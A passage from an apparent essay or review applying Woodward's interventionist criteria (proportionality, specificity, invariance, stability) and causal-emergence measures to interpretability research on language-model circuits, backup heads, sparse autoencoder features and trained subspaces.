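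PROP = I(E; Ĉ) / H(E, Ĉ).

It equals 1 when both terms are zero. Dividing by the effect's entropy instead gives the share of the effect's variation that the cause determines. Gebharter and Eronen call this share the specificity of the cause and regard it as a measure of causal power. Dividing by the cause's entropy gives the specificity of the effect, which measures how much one can learn about the cause from the effect.

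If the 16 states of the two-neuron network are equally likely, the output unit fires with probability 10/16, so the entropy of firing is 0.95 bits. When h₁ is 0, 1, 2 and 3, the unit fires with probability 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 respectively. Knowing h₁ leaves an average uncertainty of (0.81 + 1 + 0.81 + 0)/4 = 0.66 bits, so h₁ carries 0.30 bits of information about firing.

| Cause | Its entropy (bits) | Information about firing (bits) | Divided by effect's entropy | Divided by cause's entropy | PROP |
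|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| The pair | 4.00 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The sum | 2.66 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| "Sum at least 3" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pair, the sum and the yes-or-no variable all determine whether the unit fires, so they carry the same information about firing. (P*) likewise ranks them equally. PROP, like (P), penalizes distinctions that make no difference to firing, so it favors the yes-or-no variable. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that Woodward in effect gave up proportionality and relied on the specificity of the cause when he replaced (P) with (P*).

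If the output is the sum itself, its entropy is 2.66 bits. The pair and the sum each still determine it completely, but the yes-or-no variable carries only 0.95 bits of information about it. PROP is 1 for the sum, 0.66 for the pair and 0.36 for the yes-or-no variable.

These measures don't solve Franklin-Hall's problem of the variable with only two colors. If an experimenter uses only the states (0, 0) and (3, 3), equally often, the cause carries one bit of information about firing and has a PROP of 1. These values can be interpreted only after someone has decided which states the probabilities should cover.

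### A limit on coarse causes

Gebharter and Eronen use their measures to ask whether a higher-level cause can do better than the finer states that realize it. For proportionality, the answer depends on the case. Suppose there are two possible mental states, each realized by two brain states, and all four brain states are equally likely. If a later mental state depends only on the earlier one, the earlier mental state has a PROP of 1 for it, while the earlier brain state has a PROP of 0.5. If the effect is instead the exact later brain state, and each earlier brain state leads to a different one, the earlier brain state has a PROP of 1 and the earlier mental state 0.5.

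List and Menzies argued that most higher-level causes are more proportional than their realizers, because the details of how they are realized usually make no difference. Gebharter and Eronen agree that a higher-level cause is at least as proportional when the details make no difference at all, but they doubt that this condition often holds. It fails, for example, if a mental state produces a second one with probability 0.7 when one brain state realizes it and 0.69 when another does. The higher-level cause may still be more proportional, but one needs to know the actual probabilities to tell.

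They prove that the specificity of a coarse cause is never higher than that of its realizer. The finer state fixes the value of the coarse one, so it already contains all the information that the coarse cause carries about the effect. Grouping states can lose information about the effect but never add any. In one of their invented examples, the coarse cause has higher PROP than its realizer (0.085 against 0.069) but lower specificity (0.158 against 0.195).

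They think specificity measures how well a cause lets us answer what-if questions, so they conclude that a higher-level explanation can at best equal a lower-level one, which it does when Woodward's conditional irrelevance holds. They set aside practical advantages, such as being easier to understand. The same limit applies to networks, where a learned feature, subspace or any other summary computed from a layer's activations cannot carry more information about the output than those activations do.

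### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016) argues for what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a coarse causal model can be more informative than a complete model of the same system. He calls this causal emergence.

Hoel's original measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when an experimenter sets every present state equally often. His first example is a system with eight states. Each of the first seven leads to one of those seven at random, and the eighth always leads to itself. This system has just over half a bit of effective information. Merging the first seven states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit.

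The same thing happens with the two neurons. Setting the pair to each of its 16 states equally often gives 0.95 bits of information about whether the unit fires. Setting the sum to each of its seven values equally often gives 0.99 bits, because the unit fires for four of the seven. Setting the yes/no variable "sum at least 3" to each of its two values equally often gives 1 bit.

This is consistent with the limit that Gebharter and Eronen proved, because they compare a coarse cause with a fine one under the same probabilities, while Hoel gives each description its own probabilities. In the example, setting the yes-or-no variable to each value equally often makes the unit fire half the time instead of 10 times in 16. An experimenter can get the same firing rate with the pair by setting each of the 10 firing states with probability 1/20 and each of the other six with probability 1/12. The pair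 then also carries 1 bit, so the entire gain comes from changing how often each state occurs, not from the coarser description.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, make this choice of probabilities, together with the averaging it involves, their main complaint. A uniform distribution is something the theorist adds, and real systems need not behave that way. They show that it can lead to bad variables. One of their examples has three states, which lead to states 1, 2 and 3 with these probabilities:

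| Present state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under Hoel's theory, states 1 and 2 should be merged because merging them raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, even though state 1 is twice as likely as state 2 to lead to state 3. Setting the merged state is an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol, because its effect depends on which underlying state is produced. Hoel removes the ambiguity by defining the intervention as an equal mixture of the two states, which Eberhardt and Lee call ad hoc. On this definition, setting a thermostat to 80°F has the average effect of every arrangement of molecules with that temperature, including very odd ones. Similarly, if a coarse state combines one fine state that would leave an animal alive with another that would kill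 it, setting the coarse state gives the animal a one-half probability of dying.

They also found that the result can depend on how often someone observes the system. In another three-state example, maximizing effective information over one time step merges two states, but maximizing it over two steps merges none. A description of the system's own causal structure should not change in this way. They recommend using only the probabilities of effects given interventions, without assuming how often the interventions occur.

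In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) is also skeptical, concluding that effective information supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what we can learn about a system.

### Hoel's reply

Hoel anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that the experimenter's interventions reveal a causal structure that already exists, and that nature may supply inputs with the right frequencies. Eberhardt and Lee respond that whether nature does so is an empirical question. Until someone checks, the theory describes what a system could do with ideal inputs.

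In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found that a coarse description could score higher than a finer one on all of them. They trace this to two components that the measures share, sufficiency (the probability of the effect given the cause) and necessity (1 minus the probability of the effect without the cause), both of which can rise when states are merged.

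In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) builds a new version from these ingredients or generalizations of them. One generalization is determinism, which is high when each state has a predictable successor. The other is degeneracy, which is high when many states lead to the same few successors. The new score can be written as determinism minus degeneracy, and Hoel adds up its gains along a path from the finest description to coarser ones. Several scales can therefore contribute, whereas the original theory selected only one. Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution but no longer requires it, and gives an example where the gain appears with the frequencies the system itself produces.

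That case has eight states in two groups of four, and the system never leaves its group. If it moves at random within the group, the present state carries 1 bit about the next one, which is the group it will be in. Merging each group into one state leaves exactly 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The new score is the effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. It rises from 1/3 to 1 because the number of states falls from eight to two while the effective information stays at 1 bit.

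This answers the objection about uniform distributions, at least for this case, but it changes what emergence means. The coarse description gives the same information as the fine-grained one with less irrelevant detail. That is close to what PROP measures, and Gebharter and Eronen already accept that coarse causes can score higher on PROP.

Hoel says that causal emergence vanishes when a system's finest description has no randomness and no two states share an effect. A network's computation from input to output probabilities has almost no randomness, but vast numbers of internal states lead to the same answer. Causal emergence should therefore be easy to find in networks, and finding it would be weak evidence that a coarse variable is the right one to cite.

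### Looking for side effects

All these measures compare one cause with one effect, so they cannot detect whether the cause has other effects. To test selectivity, a researcher has to choose other possible effects and check whether the cause produces them.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures specificity for factual knowledge, using things with several attributes, such as Paris, which has a country, a continent and a language. A researcher proposes some part of the model's activations as the variable for one attribute, such as the continent, and replaces its value with the value from a run on Tokyo. The model should then output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as its language. The overall score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. Replacing the entire activation would also change the other attributes,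 and replacing nothing would leave the continent unchanged, so neither scores well.

Of the several methods tested on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, the best was a version of distributed alignment search trained both to change the intended attribute and to leave the others alone. Sparse autoencoders did worse, which is not very surprising, since their training doesn't reward separating a city's continent from its language. Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, were hard to separate with any method.

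A failure to separate country from language is not necessarily a fault in the variable. If a model infers a city's language from its country, then changing the model's representation of Paris's country to Japan should also change the language to Japanese, and a test that expects French will count this as a side effect. To tell whether the variable is at fault, a researcher would have to find out whether the change in language depends on the change in country, for instance by holding the model's representation of the country fixed later in the network.

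Other studies measure the side effects of steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a learned feature for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The model became harder to trick into answering harmful requests, but its scores fell on general benchmarks unrelated to refusal.

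*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Another language model rated each response on whether it contained the intended concept, did what the user had asked, and was fluent. A zero on any of these ratings made the total score zero. Stronger steering tended to produce responses that contained more of the concept but followed the user's request less well. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with features from sparse autoencoders.

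Side effects like these may come from the intervention rather than the feature. Woodward discusses John Locke's observation that pounding an almond changes its color. Pounding also changes many other properties, so it is a poor way to find out what the color does. Adding a large multiple of a feature's direction may be similarly crude, because it can push the activations far outside their normal range. A fairer test of selectivity would keep the feature within the range it reaches on ordinary text. If the refusal feature still lowered unrelated benchmark scores at those strengths, that would be good reason to think it does more than control refusal.

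## Invariance and stability across inputs and settings

An attention head or a direction may give a researcher fine control over an answer on one set of prompts and none on another. Woodward's last two criteria concern how far a causal relation extends, either to new values of the cause (invariance) or to new background conditions (stability). (Some philosophers, at times including Woodward, use "invariance" for both.)

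### Changing the cause and changing the background

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, uses a spring to distinguish invariance from stability. A spring extended by X exerts a force F = −kX. This relation breaks down if the spring is stretched too far, which is a limit on its invariance. It also breaks down at extreme temperatures, but temperature doesn't appear in the equation, so that is a limit on its stability.

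A relation can explain something only if it is invariant under at least some interventions on the cause, even if it holds everywhere. For example, every region of space contains background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. But warming the radiation in one region would not warm it in the others, because all of it dates from the early universe. The temperature in one region therefore does not explain the temperature in another. Among relations that meet this condition, those that hold under a wider range of interventions give deeper explanations.

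Woodward offers this to replace the old demand that explanations cite laws of nature, which had led philosophers to argue over whether biology has any. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, half of an organism's eggs or sperm carry one copy of a given gene and half carry the other. Some genes get into more than half, and the pattern is common only because natural selection favored it. Woodward thinks the law can still explain how gene frequencies change in a population that follows it. The law only has to keep holding under some changes in the quantities the explanation cites, such as how common a gene is or how much it helps its bearers.

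A circuit in a trained network is similar. Training produced it, further training could destroy it, and other networks may lack it. By Woodward's standard, none of this prevents it from explaining what the network does now.

### Background conditions in a network

*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) adopts Woodward's definition of a background circumstance. A circumstance is background to the claim that X causes Y if the values of X and Y carry no explicit information about whether it holds. For example, whether the gas pedal is properly connected to the motor is background to the claim that pressing the pedal makes a car speed up.

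If the cause is one activation in a language model and the effect is the model's answer, the background includes the wording of the prompt, the model's other components, and its weights, which further training would change. When a researcher averages over many prompts, the background also includes the distribution those prompts come from.

An interchange intervention can test either criterion. Inserting activations from prompts about Poland, Japan and Peru, one at a time, into "The capital of France is" tests invariance, because only the value of the cause changes. To test stability, a researcher could insert the Poland activation into several differently worded questions about France. An average over random pairs of prompts mixes the two tests, so a low score could reflect a failure of either criterion.

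Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested invariance in finer steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to various points on a scale λ. At λ = 1 they have their normal value, at λ = −1 the value they take on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. At each setting, the researchers measured how much some later part of the network, r, contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of the 81 parts they could test, the contribution varied with λ roughly along a straight line:

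E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Lines fitted to the contributions at 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each part's range. The response levels off beyond −1, so this relation, like the spring's, is invariant only within limits.

Evidence about stability is more mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on stability across inputs and training. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of several models and found that the algorithm stayed the same while the components implementing it fluctuated. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the published circuit for GPT-2's two-name task fails systematically on some harmless inputs. Joshi and colleagues treat whether findings from tested prompts extend to new ones as a separate question, known in causal inference as transportability, which needs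 its own assumptions.

### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo argue that philosophers have used "stability" for two different virtues. A claim has breadth if it holds in many circumstances, and guidance if it specifies the circumstances required for it to hold.

Suppose people with a certain gene take risks, and one of them goes bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" is a poor explanation, because it holds only for people who can afford to jump and live near a place that offers it. We could instead make the broader claim that the gene causes risk-taking. Or we could keep bungee-jumping as the effect and state those conditions, which tells us when the claim holds but doesn't make it apply more widely. Similarly, "high LDL causes heart disease" applies to exactly the same patients as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but it also identifies the harmful kind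 of cholesterol.

The two virtues can conflict. Imagine a drug that usually cures people with one variant of a gene. Among people with another variant, it cures some and harms others, and nobody can give a simple description of which people it cures. "The drug causes recovery" covers more of the cures, while "the drug causes recovery in people with the first variant" is safer to act on. Blanchard and colleagues think the better choice depends on whether one cares more about maximizing benefits or avoiding harm.

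If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse requests in English but not in Welsh, a researcher could restrict the claim that the direction causes refusal to English, or look for a later variable through which refusals in both languages pass. Blanchard and colleagues observe that claims about later links in a causal chain are usually broader. For instance, pregnancy can cause a blocked artery in the lung by causing a blood clot, but clots have other causes too, so the claim about clots covers more cases. Breadth can't be the only goal, though, because then the best explanation would always be the one based on the last layer's activations.

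### Backup heads

Other components are an especially troublesome part of the background because they can respond to the intervention. In GPT-2's two-name task, three attention heads copy the right name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that removing all three reduces the model's preference for that name by only 5%, because other heads compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of about 11% (0.28 from 2.57) and attributes the compensation to eight backup heads.

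This ablation makes the main heads appear to matter little. A backup head can also appear irrelevant, since removing it may change nothing while the main heads are in place. Yet removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies this as preemption, as when Suzy throws a rock and Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't, and argues that testing one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes.

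Interventionists would hold the backups fixed. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze the likely backups at their normal outputs, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. The main heads are therefore causes of the answer, but their effect is unstable because it is large only if the backups do not respond.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ranking heads by how much more each one matters after the main heads are removed. They prove that measuring each head in the intact model can give identical results for a dormant backup and a useless head, so the comparison is necessary. Their ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

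*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation outside GPT-2, between the attention layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. That model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which researchers had suspected of causing the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names themselves on a wider range of text, so "backup" is not a fixed role.

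Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. Of their 68 parts, 52 had a negative slope γ_r, which they call counterweights. A typical counterweight opposes the correct verdict in the intact model, and weakening the signal from the core neurons reduces its opposition. The apparent repair is then a relation that already existed before any part was removed. In the two-name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

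The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a part can look dormant while following the same rule throughout. For example, if own_r is 2 and γ_r is −2, the part contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when λ is 0. Where such a rule holds, a researcher can state one invariant relation instead of listing what happens under each ablation. Ahmad and colleagues mostly tested parts whose weights already linked them to words for truth or falsity, so it is unclear how many other parts behave this way.

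### Every circuit in a small network

Redundancy also means that several circuits may reproduce the same behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts them in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In this network, 85 different subgraphs computed XOR perfectly when run by themselves, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. The paper also starts from two candidate algorithms and looks for places where the network might carry them out. It finds 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

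The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit could be counted even if it contained a smaller one that also counted. But many of the interpretations involve different algorithms, and preferring the smallest circuit still did not narrow them to one. It would also be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. The researchers leave open whether uniqueness matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. They also acknowledge that toy networks may differ from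 language models.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues looked for non-unique circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew on all four.

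They extracted each circuit with a program that tests the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks one by one. The program replaces a connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output barely changes, the program discards the connection. They ran it on five models under five conditions, with three fresh sets of prompts for each combination, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the circuit's own band. Removing a circuit from the model cut accuracy to less than 0.5% in all 75 cases.

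The circuits look specialized. In every model, circuits from the same band share slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands score 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands score only 71.7% on the rarer ones.

To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others. In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Gains are in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

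| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Connections that seem specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones. Their gain on other conditions is 81% to 97% of their gain on the original condition, while the same number of random connections adds at most 0.028. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization.

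A small advantage of between 0.016 and 0.029 remains on the original condition. It disappears when the researchers ablate with zeros, but nearly all the gains also disappear in the three largest models, leaving little to compare. When they ablate with averages, the advantage is not statistically significant, although in the largest model the gain on other conditions falls to 66% of the gain on the original one. The evidence is therefore clearest for the ablation method the researchers used to find the circuits.

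They also exchanged activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, almost regardless of whether the two prompts came from the same band. These exchanges worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the target word, so they are stronger evidence that the model represents the answer in the same way across bands than that it reaches the answer by the same steps.

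Word frequency does have one real effect. The models settle on rare words later, about 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words.

The connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Those that appear in all five recover much less, 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

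A common but looser evaluation hides this failure because it keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions score about 12% by themselves and 97% under the looser evaluation. In the smallest model, the looser evaluation raises the score by 22 percentage points.

### Checks and limits

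A method that never detects specialization would also have given these results, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew specialization existed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP blocks.

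The method detected the difference in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Connections specific to one rule did not help on the other.

A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Connections specific to one band again transferred well, at 94% to 99%, and those shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time. Only the 410-million-parameter model showed a statistically reliable advantage of 0.019 on the original band.

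The study covers one family of models, two simple tasks and one way of varying the input. The copying tests could miss an advantage smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The program also keeps or discards each connection at every text position together, so the bands could still differ in where they use a connection, or in which features they use inside a component. The positive control shows that the method can detect two clearly separate mechanisms in a network built to have them, which may be easier than detecting competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

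### What the circuits share

A circuit in the largest Pythia model contains over 2,000 of the model's 80,581 connections. Explaining copying by listing them is like explaining Sophie's pecking by citing scarlet rather than red. Under Woodward's (P\*), the list omits the fact that other sets of connections would also have worked. Under List and Menzies's stricter account, this particular set did not make the difference. Makou and colleagues don't discuss proportionality, but they warn against treating a single circuit as the unique mechanism.

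In the largest model, the connections that all the circuits have in common recover only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, so citing those connections instead would leave most of that accuracy unexplained. A committee shows how this can happen. If any three of its five members make a quorum, no member belongs to every quorum. The quorums share the condition that at least three members are present, which many different sets of members meet.

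For copying, the shared condition is probably a procedure. Some attention heads record which word came before each position. Others, called induction heads, use this record to find where the current word appeared earlier, and copy the word that followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads that showed the attention pattern typical of induction heads belonged to the part common to all conditions. A description of this procedure is more stable than any list of connections, because it remains true when one adequate set of connections replaces another. But a researcher who wants to know what ablating a particular connection would do still needs the list.

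Another reason not to read a circuit as a list of what the model uses is that all the connections are active in normal operation, including many that the program discarded. A circuit is a set of connections that is enough when everything else has been ablated.

### Prompt families

Different inputs sometimes seem to engage different mechanisms. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt, working backward from the answer. When an attention head attends from one word to another, they look for the signals from earlier components that caused this. They remove the most important signals one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold.

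In GPT-2, the circuits for the two-name task form two clusters that depend on the order of the names. One comes from prompts that mention the right answer first, such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and the other from prompts that mention it second. Pythia-160M has more and smaller clusters, which follow the wording of the sentence. Makou and colleagues call each such group of prompts a prompt family.

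The same GPT-2 head copies the name in both clusters but receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that cue is useless, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. In a multilingual model, circuits for the same task group first by the order of the names and then by language.

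The claim "this head copies the right name" is broad and holds for both name orders. Adding how the head finds the name in each order would make the claim more informative. Explaining why the model succeeds on a particular prompt requires that detail, but predicting what happens without the head may not.

Makou and colleagues note that this study did not test whether circuits from one cluster work on prompts from another, so the differences in connections could be spurious. The different signals are better evidence, since they suggest that the head responds to different information. But the threshold for attention is a rule of thumb, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's labels are only suggestive.

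### Stable relations and reproducible methods

A method can give different results each time it is run even if every relation it finds is stable. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three extractions from the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on prompts from another extraction as on their own, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. The extraction program does not reliably identify which connections matter, but the circuits it finds keep working on new prompts of the same kind. The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders that produce different features in different training runs.

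A deterministic extraction program would return the same circuit every time from the same prompts, but that circuit might still fail when the names in the prompts change order. Testing the circuit's stability requires changing the background conditions, such as by using new prompts or training the model further, because repeating the extraction tests only the method.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why extracted circuits might differ:

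- The program is unstable, so small differences between prompts change which connections it keeps.
- Several small subgraphs perform the task equally well.
- The model itself contains independent routes to the answer.

Their results directly support the first two. The third remains possible, and testing it would require ablating several circuits in the same model. Removing any one circuit destroyed the behavior, which suggests that no model had a complete spare route outside the removed circuit, though the corrupted activations could have disrupted such a route.

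One recommendation for making results more reproducible is to extract a circuit at least three times and keep the connections that appear in most runs. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the accompanying experiments. To learn whether a circuit for rare words is a different mechanism from one for common words, a researcher still has to test each circuit on the other's prompts.

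## Neurons, learned features and subspaces compared

Someone who explains a behavior by citing a circuit still has to choose the circuit's units, which could be neurons, learned features or subspaces. In 2023 many researchers switched from neurons to features learned by sparse autoencoders, but in 2026 several groups argued that neurons had been good units all along.

### Why researchers left neurons

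*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron, the obvious unit of a network's computation, is not a natural unit for human understanding. When a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both figures in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and he now thinks the field misread much of the evidence against neurons.

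Learned features looked far more promising. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. For features like this one, they wanted to show that the concept is reliably present in the input when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behavior in a relevant way. Only the second claim bears on Woodward's minimal condition, since the first is about how well a description fits the feature. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether the features captured what the model computes.

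The low scores of 2023 also reflected how well neurons could be described. A neuron that nobody can describe may still make a large difference to the output, so a score of 0 out of 14 did not show that neurons were poor causes. It did suggest that citing them would tell people little about what the output depends on, which is a defect in an explanation.

### Dictionaries that change

A researcher training a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it will learn, and these features make up its dictionary. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a short account of the 2023 work, described this number as a "knob" for resolution, with larger dictionaries giving a finer view of the model. If dictionary size affected only resolution, a researcher could achieve proportionality by adjusting the size until the level of detail fitted the explanandum.

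Two results from 2025 made this view harder to accept. Leask and colleagues showed that features vary with dictionary size and can merge across dictionaries, and argued from this that features are not canonical units of analysis. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and got substantially different features.

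In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on activations from one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

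The features that almost never reappear (unstable features) have less effect on GPT-2's predictions than those that almost always do (stable features). Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still harmed the predictions much less. The features' automatic descriptions also differ, with "substring" occurring in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively.

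A feature can fail to reappear even though the new run has found the same region of activation space. Suppose three features in one run point along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run learns

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔).

These are also at right angles to one another and span the same subspace. But the highest cosine similarity between an old direction and a new one is ⅔, which is below 0.7, so none of the three features reappears.

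Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2, where the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and largely the same dimensions in every run. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognize unstable features by their directions did almost as well on another. In an artificial data set whose true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, sparse autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the features.

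Changing the seed changes the sparse autoencoder but not GPT-2, so the seed isn't a background condition in Woodward's sense. A feature that appears in only one run out of 96 can still be a cause of the output. Its absence from the other runs suggests that nothing in the activations favors its direction over others in the same subspace. If so, an explanation that cites the feature contains an arbitrary choice that could be avoided by citing the subspace.

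But the subspace can be too large to be informative. The unstable features in this study have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space, so saying that an answer depends on their subspace rules out very little. The stable features are a better choice. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled several runs to build dictionaries mostly out of stable features, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations.

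Reproducible features can have other faults. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and weighted each feature by its share of the total activation on an input. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active ones typically accounted for 7.8% of the total. The features with the largest shares were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. Ordinary scores don't reflect this because they give every feature equal weight. But a feature can have a large share of activation without having a large effect on the output, and Zhang and Wang note that even a dictionary that met all their criteria might not be suitable for causal claims.

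### Subspaces trained for a purpose

Learned features also do worse than subspaces that researchers train to carry a particular variable. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, distributed alignment search, which trains such subspaces, located the variables of known algorithms better than features or neurons did, and features did no better than neurons. In that benchmark, "neurons" meant single entries of a layer's activations, not hidden units of an MLP block. These results agree with those of the RAVEL tests on facts about cities.

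The comparison is uneven because only distributed alignment search starts with the variable that the researcher wants. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without this information, and neurons are part of the network whatever the researcher's question. This gives trained subspaces an advantage for explaining one particular behavior, since proportionality requires a cause whose values fit the explanandum and the training searches for such a cause.

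The same freedom makes success weaker evidence. A search through every direction can find mixtures that change the output by an unusual route, such as the one in GPT-2's MLP block. A researcher looking for a neuron with a strong effect also searches, but through a layer's thousands of neurons rather than a continuous space, and can't adjust a neuron to fit the hypothesis. Other things being equal, I would therefore trust a neuron more than a trained direction with the same effect.

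### Circuits of neurons

If features are partly arbitrary and trained subspaces are too easy to fit, neurons look attractive again, provided a manageable number of them can account for a behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Harder prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

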